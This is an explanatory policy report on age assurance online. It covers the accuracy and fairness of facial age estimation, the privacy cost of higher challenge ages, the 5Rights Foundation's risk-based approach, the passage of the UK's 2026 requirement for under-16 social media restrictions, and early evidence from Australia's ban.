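- **Liveness detection.** This establishes that the camera is looking at a live person and not a photograph. Of 29 services that used facial estimation, 25 said they had it and two used video selfies, which serve the same purpose. The other two were still considering it.
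- **Age inference.** Four social media services used this as their first method. Ofcom compared the number of users they treated as children with its own estimates of how many children used them. Some services' figures were consistently lower, which suggests that they had missed many children.

The last comparison is imperfect, because Ofcom's estimates included people who were not logged in, while the services mostly counted accounts. But it supports the regulator's "long-standing, serious doubts" about some inference models. It also weakens Kidron's 2021 argument that companies already know enough to identify children, since a company may hold a great deal of data about a user and still get their age wrong.

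The dating services show why a company's own figures can mislead. Of the users who had completed a check, the services later identified fewer than 0.04% as children. Yet in a separate audience panel, 12% of internet users aged 15 to 17 visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps in December 2025, the same share as in May, before the duties began. The December figure is based on only 118 teenagers, and a visit does not prove that the teenager got past the check. Still, the services' figure may be low because they failed to notice children who were using the apps. They have since begun to add challenge ages and liveness detection.

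Less is known about how accuracy varies between groups. 5Rights Foundation warned in 2021 that some systems had failed on very light or very dark skin. Two services gave Ofcom results broken down by group, such as sex, skin tone or age band, and services that found differences generally called them modest. Several others relied on their suppliers' tests without showing whose faces the suppliers had used or how well those faces represented British users. Ofcom said it was concerned about how many services had no evidence of their own. Some companies therefore cannot yet show that they meet Ofcom's fairness criterion.

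The figures also do not show how many adults the checks wrongly stop. On average, 57.8% of users who completed a check passed it, but nobody knows how many of the rest were children. Appeals could help show this, but only six services told Ofcom how many they had upheld, and many offered no appeal.

### The price of a higher challenge age

A made-up example shows how stopping more children can reduce adults' privacy. Suppose a service for adults has 100,000 users, of whom 10,000 are children. It estimates everyone's age from their face and asks for a document if the estimate is below a set "challenge age". With a lower challenge age, it asks 95% of children and 8% of adults for a document. With a higher one, it asks 99% of children and 25% of adults.

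| Result of the face check | Lower challenge age | Higher challenge age |
|---|---|---|
| Children let through | 500 | 100 |
| Children stopped | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| Adults let through | 82,800 | 67,500 |
| Adults stopped, who must show a document | 7,200 | 22,500 |

The higher challenge age stops 400 more children, but 15,300 more adults have to show a document, or about 38 for each extra child. The service has traded one kind of error for another, because the software is no more accurate than before. The trade is worse when fewer users are children. If only 1,000 of the 100,000 users were children, the same change would stop 40 more children, and 16,830 more adults would have to show a document.

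Whether this is worth it depends on how harmful the content is and what happens to the documents. Better software would reduce both kinds of error. Services can also offer alternatives to documents. One pornography provider offered five methods, none of them facial estimation. Of the completed checks, 55% used an estimate based on the user's email address and another 24% went through a mobile network. Rescorla and colleagues recommend letting users choose between methods instead of making everyone try them in a fixed order, because some people can then pick a more private one.

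### Checks below 18

Most of these alternatives are unavailable when the age limit is lower. The British government plans to ban under-16s from some social media in spring 2027, and asked the regulator, Ofcom, which checks would work at that age. In its reply, *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026), Ofcom accepted four methods: photo ID matching, digital identity services, bank records and facial estimation. Credit card, mobile network and email checks are not on the list because, as Stanciuc (2026) explained in *UK social media ban*, they can only show that a user is 18 or over.

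Facial estimation would need a challenge age of over 18 to enforce a limit of 16, according to Geist. Most 16- and 17-year-olds would then fail the face check even if the software judged their age correctly, and would probably have to use photo ID. Document checks would therefore affect almost a whole age group, rather than just young-looking adults as in the example above, and 16- and 17-year-olds are less likely than adults to own a suitable document. Stanciuc cites an Ofcom estimate that about 90% of them have a bank account, so bank records could help many but not all.

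Rescorla and colleagues thought that a parent's consent or declaration would often be the most practical option below 18. But they warned that a service can much more easily confirm that an adult claims to be a child's parent than that the claim is true. Ofcom rejected parental consent for the age limit of 16 because some parents give a false age to help their children get round restrictions. The two positions are compatible because parental consent can be available to nearly everyone and still be easy to cheat.

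### How children get round the checks

Rescorla and colleagues found that children can circumvent every kind of age assurance, and that no system could stop every child without also blocking many adults. A virtual private network (VPN) lets users get around one country's rules, but it works less well in mobile apps, which can request the phone's location. An adult or an older friend can take the check for a child. On a computer, a user may be able to bypass the camera and send a fake video.

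According to Ofcom, daily use of VPN apps in the UK rose from about 1.2 million people before the July 2025 duties to 2.2 million afterwards, but the data do not show how many were children. In a survey of 2,167 children aged 11 to 17 in March 2026, a quarter had used a VPN in the previous six months, but only 5% had used one to reach content or features meant for older people. In another survey, 16% of those aged 13 to 17 said they knew how to get round a strong age check, and 5% said they had done so in the past year. Children may not admit this to a researcher, so the true figures could be higher.

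Users reportedly fooled the face checks on Reddit and Discord with pictures of a video game character, and others have made fake driving licences online. The Age Verification Providers Association told Ofcom that such tricks usually work only where a service has weakened or switched off its safeguards. The association represents the companies that sell the checks, but its explanation fits the gaps in liveness detection that Ofcom found.

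It is easier for children looking for pornography to visit a site that does not check ages. Ofcom monitored the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14 and found that 47% of the pornography services they visited had no age checks. Search engines sometimes led them to these services. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography services in the UK had introduced checks and ten others had blocked British users, but smaller sites were much less likely to comply. Ofcom has investigated the providers of 88 adult services, and 73% of those services have since added checks or blocked UK users.

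## When a service should check ages, redesign or exclude children

In 2021, 5Rights Foundation argued that age checks should be proportionate to the risk, that risks add up across features, and that a service made safe for everyone needs no check. In *Age Assurance as a spectrum* (2026), it told companies to remove harmful features for all users where they can, and to use age checks for the risks that remain.

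5Rights listed services that are unlikely to need a check. Some do not interest children, and others, whether for children or mixed audiences, already meet high standards of safety and privacy. Banks know their customers' ages from other records. News sites and encyclopaedias may also be exempt because children have a right to information. Another example is a town library's website. Staff usually establish a reader's age when they issue the library card, so a second check online would only collect more data.

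### An invented social app

Suppose that a photo-sharing app called Lantern has public profiles, private messages from anyone, and advertising targeted at each user's interests. 5Rights offers no formula for such a case, but its reasoning would lead to roughly these results:

| Version of Lantern | What could happen to a child | Proportionate response |
|---|---|---|
| All three features | A stranger finds the child's profile and writes in private, while the company profiles the child for advertisers | Strong check before anyone can use these features |
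| No public profiles | Strangers cannot browse for children, but can write to a child whose username they know | Check before strangers can message a user, and before targeted advertising |
| No private messages | Strangers can see the child's photos, but cannot write privately in the app | Check before a profile becomes public, and before targeted advertising |
| No targeted advertising | Strangers can still find the child and write in private | Strong check for profiles and messages |
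| None of the three | Little, if moderators remove harmful posts | No check |

Removing either public profiles or private messages makes it much harder for a stranger to find a child and then talk to them alone. Removing the advertising ends the commercial profiling but does not reduce that danger.

The last version is also the safest for privacy, because nobody has to prove their age. But it would earn less money, and adults who wanted a public audience would have to go elsewhere. 5Rights suggests a compromise for social media in which anyone can join without a strict check and a user faces one only when turning on a risky feature. If 30,000 of Lantern's 100,000 users did so, the other 70,000 would never face a check. The compromise still depends on how good the check is, since a child who passes it gets the riskiest features.

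### The February 2026 report

5Rights wrote its 2026 report for the European Union, with funding from the Lego Group. The report ranks age assurance methods by robustness but does not assign a fixed check to each level of risk. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which the report explains, come closer to doing that. The table combines the report and the guidelines.

| Risk to children | Check | Typical methods |
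|---|---|---|
| High, or a legal minimum age applies, or the service's terms set a limit of 18 because of the risks | Age verification | Documents, digital identity, age tokens |
| Medium, or the service's terms set a limit below 18 because of the risks | Age estimation | Facial estimation, email history, age inference |
| Low | Self-declaration at most | Birth date or tick box |
| Safe for everyone by design | None | None |

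The third row gives only the charity's view, because the Commission does not accept self-declaration as a suitable method at all. The guidelines also do not define "high" and "medium" risk, and 5Rights Foundation asked regulators to supply the missing criteria. Without them, two companies with similar features could rate their risks differently and choose different checks.

5Rights also considered where a check should take place. A phone can store its owner's age, an app store or browser can pass on an age token, and a service can check either everyone at the entrance or only the people who want a certain feature. For pornography, 5Rights wants a strong check on the whole site. For social media, it would turn off high-risk features by default for children, including live location sharing, recommendations of adult strangers as friends, and AI chatbots. Games can also reduce risk through design,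 as in the charity's example of letting friends play together online only if they know each other's passwords, which makes contact with strangers less likely.

5Rights bases this approach on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child and three EU laws:

- **The Digital Services Act** requires online platforms that minors can use to provide a high level of privacy, safety and security. It also bans advertising to minors based on profiling.
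- **The General Data Protection Regulation** requires parental consent for children under 16 when a service relies on consent to process their data. Member states can lower that age to 13.
- **The Audiovisual Media Services Directive** reserves the strictest access controls for the most harmful videos, such as pornography.

These laws support matching the age check to the risk, but they leave gaps. The charity pointed out that gaming and smaller businesses can fall outside the Digital Services Act.

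5Rights has changed its demands since 2021, when it wanted a statutory code in Britain. Europe now has laws that refer to age assurance, so 5Rights asks for enforcement, an EU standard that builds on IEEE 2089.1, and independent certification of the tools. It has become stricter about age inference, calling invasive profiling unlawful, and warns that puzzles and language tasks can exclude neurodivergent people. It looks more favourably on age tokens from independent providers. Its youth ambassadors feared that platforms running their own checks would watch them more closely, although young people who volunteer for a campaigning charity may not be typical of their age group.

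In June 2026 the Foundation for Information Policy Research, a British think tank, objected that mandatory age checks leave harmful design untouched and shut out vulnerable people. 5Rights agrees with much of this. It puts redesign first, acknowledges that many people lack documents, and wants services to offer several methods of checking age. But it thinks redesign can require checks, because a company that wants to turn off a feature only for children has to know which users are children. The objection is stronger against a check on a whole service, where anyone who fails loses all access, than against a check on one feature.

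### The case for a minimum age

Supporters of a minimum age of 16 for social media think that children need protection now and that parents cannot provide it alone. The Conservatives (2026) said that health professionals, teachers, police chiefs and parents backed them, and that the country needed no more evidence or consultation. Lord Nash, the Conservative peer who led the campaign in the Lords, argued that companies had engineered their products to be addictive. In an April 2026 debate, which Westminster Brief reproduces, he told peers that Meta, the owner of Instagram, had found in tests that its algorithms recommended nearly four times as many children to suspected groomers as to ordinary adults.

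Nash rejected curfews and time limits because a harmful feature is still harmful when a child uses it for less time. He thought parental controls would only make family arguments worse. Baroness Barran, another Conservative, added that the law already sets age limits for gambling and pornography, and that strong checks were working for both. The Australian government, which introduced the first national ban for under-16s in December 2025, similarly compares its ban with the minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). A single age limit is also easier for families to understand than a separate risk assessment for every app.

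Nash's evidence about groomers supports changing the algorithm as much as it supports removing the children. The two sides differ mainly on whether regulators can make companies change their products soon enough. Supporters of a ban doubt that they can, and Kidron largely shares that doubt.

### How the 2026 Act came to require restrictions

On 21 January 2026, the House of Lords voted by 261 to 150 to add Nash's amendment to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill. UK Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2026) lists Kidron among those in favour. The amendment gave ministers 12 months to make regulations that would have required platforms to keep under-16s out. It also required ministers to direct the UK's chief medical officers to publish advice for parents on children's use of social media.

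Kidron voted for the ban although she did not believe in it. In her speech, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill Debate* (2026), she said child safety organisations considered a ban "blunt and partial". They thought it ignored the root harms, moved the burden from companies to families and abandoned 16- and 17-year-olds. "I agree with every single one of those points," she said. But she blamed Ofcom and the government for failing to make the Online Safety Act work, and dismissed a new government consultation as "party management". According to her website, she supported the amendment to force the Commons to act.

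Viscount Colville of Culross, a crossbencher who usually agrees with her, voted against it. He had spoken to the head of headspace, an Australian youth mental health charity. Of 3,000 young people the charity had seen since Australia's ban began, 10% named the ban among the reasons for their worsening mental health. One was a young man on an isolated farm who had lost his online LGBT support group. They had all sought help, so the figure does not show how the ban affected Australian teenagers in general, but the young man's case suggests that a ban can most hurt isolated young people who rely on online support.

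The Commons rejected the Lords' amendment in favour of a broad power for ministers to act after the consultation. The two Houses then sent the Bill back and forth, and by 27 April the government had agreed that ministers "must" use the power, rather than "may", and that they must consider addictive features. It still refused to write an age limit of 16 into the Bill, because that would pre-empt the consultation. The minister told peers to treat 24 months as the limit, with an extension only in exceptional circumstances. Nash complained that the government's amendment still gave ministers 36 months to produce the first regulations.

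Nash's proposal had become more flexible, and would have let ministers either keep under-16s off services or restrict particular features. Kidron said she would vote for it again, and offered a more detailed motion in case it failed. Hers required action within eight months, banned manipulative features, made senior executives liable and let parents seek a court order when a child was in immediate danger. It also called for a review of Ofcom's powers, because companies had paid only one fine under the Online Safety Act, of £50,000. Fines are an incomplete measure of enforcement, as most of the adult services Ofcom investigated have since added age checks or blocked British users. But age checks on pornography do little about dangerous design on social media, which was Kidron's complaint.

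The dispute ended the next day. Digital Policy Alert's *House of Lords agree amendment requiring under-16 social media restrictions* (2026) reports that peers rejected one more rival motion by 181 votes to 91 and accepted the Commons' version. In remarks published on TheyWorkForYou, Nash thanked the government for a binding commitment to "some form of age or functionality restrictions" for under-16s. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 therefore required restrictions but let ministers choose between a ban and limits on features.

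### What the government has decided

On 15 June 2026, seven weeks after the minister refused to put the age of 16 in the Bill, the government announced a social media ban for under-16s. The consultation had drawn more than 116,000 responses, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt confirms social media ban for under 16s*. The government's *Fact sheet* (2026) says that nine in ten parents supported a ban, and that two-thirds of young people thought under-16s should not be allowed on at least some platforms. People chose whether to respond, so these shares may not match national opinion.

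The government plans to follow the Australian model, which covers Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat, Facebook and X. Messaging services such as WhatsApp and Signal will stay open to children. Games and other online services will have to restrict livestreaming and contact from strangers for under-16s. Ministers intend to present the first regulations to Parliament before the end of 2026 and bring the changes into force in spring 2027. If they do, they will act much sooner than Nash and Kidron feared.

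Two details address objections from Kidron and her allies. Services will turn off livestreaming and contact from strangers by default for 16- and 17-year-olds, and ministers have also proposed default curfews, as Shehadi (2026) reported in *UK embraces social media curfews for teenagers*. Many adults will not need a new check, because their accounts are more than 16 years old or have a credit card attached. Kidron argued in 2021 that companies could learn much about users' ages from data they already held, and these exemptions apply that idea to adults.

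Child safety charities that had campaigned for tougher rules were not satisfied. Constantin (2026) reports in *UK under-16 social media ban* that they warned a blanket ban could backfire.

### Whether 5Rights can oppose a ban

5Rights spent years arguing that services can and should find out which users are children. A ban for under-16s depends on the same age assurance technology, so supporters of a ban could fairly ask why the charity objects to using it to enforce one.

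The charity answered in its February report that age assurance should give children access to suitable experiences, not just keep them out. It called blanket bans a "blunt use of age assurance" that would relieve companies of the duty to design for children and remove the pressure on regulators to enforce the law. A company that has officially removed its under-16s has less reason to make its product safe for the 16- and 17-year-olds who remain and the younger children who got past the check.

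In September 2026, 5Rights organised a letter from 144 organisations and experts to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The signatories want companies to show that a service is safe before children can use it, with independent risk assessments, certification before launch and regular audits, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Regulate tech, not kids, say 140+ organisations and experts* (2026). Leanda Barrington-Leach, the charity's executive director, criticised "quick-fix bans on kids, while toxic services continue to thrive". Weeks earlier, France's Constitutional Council had struck down a ban for under-15s. 5Rights Foundation reported that the court was concerned the law did not adequately account for differences between services or between children, which is close to the charity's own argument.

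The position is consistent, since someone can support age assurance without supporting every use of it. It also allows for exclusion. The signatories want services to restrict risky features by age, and the February report accepts that a service which poses high risks should not be open to children at all. A supporter of the ban could reply that today's social networks pose such risks, so children should stay out until the companies reduce them. The remaining difference is that 5Rights would judge each service and readmit children once it became safe, while a fixed age keeps them out however much the service improves. The charity's approach gives companies a reason to redesign, but it needs a regulator that can assess many products and is willing to close the unsafe ones to children.

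### Early results from Australia

Few companies have tried strong checks on children's services. In an OECD study of 50 online services, only two checked age systematically when users signed up. Australia therefore offers the first large test of a ban, and the results so far are weak.

The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, published its first figures on 31 July 2026. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) gives the main ones:

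| Share of Australian under-16s | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Use social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

Account ownership fell by about a fifth but use by only about a twentieth, because children can watch many videos without logging in or borrow somebody else's account. Most children aged 10 to 15 used social media as often as before, while parents knew less about what their children were doing, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026). The ban may have reduced parents' knowledge, since a child who is breaking a rule may hide it. Colville had also warned that teenagers were moving to AI services, but Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reported no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots.

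A smaller study by the University of Newcastle in Australia had similar findings. Researchers surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before the ban and three months after it began. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of the under-16s still used restricted platforms. Daily use did not change among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds. Between 15% and 19% of the adolescents said they had used a fake account.

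Only about two-thirds of the Newcastle participants had faced an age check, most often a self-declaration or a photo-based check. The eSafety Commissioner also blamed platforms for failing to use effective age assurance. These results show that a ban with weak checks changes little, but they don't show what a well-enforced ban would do. Three months is also too short to judge the effects on children's health or friendships. The regulator is investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and the Australian government plans to double the maximum fine to A$99 million.
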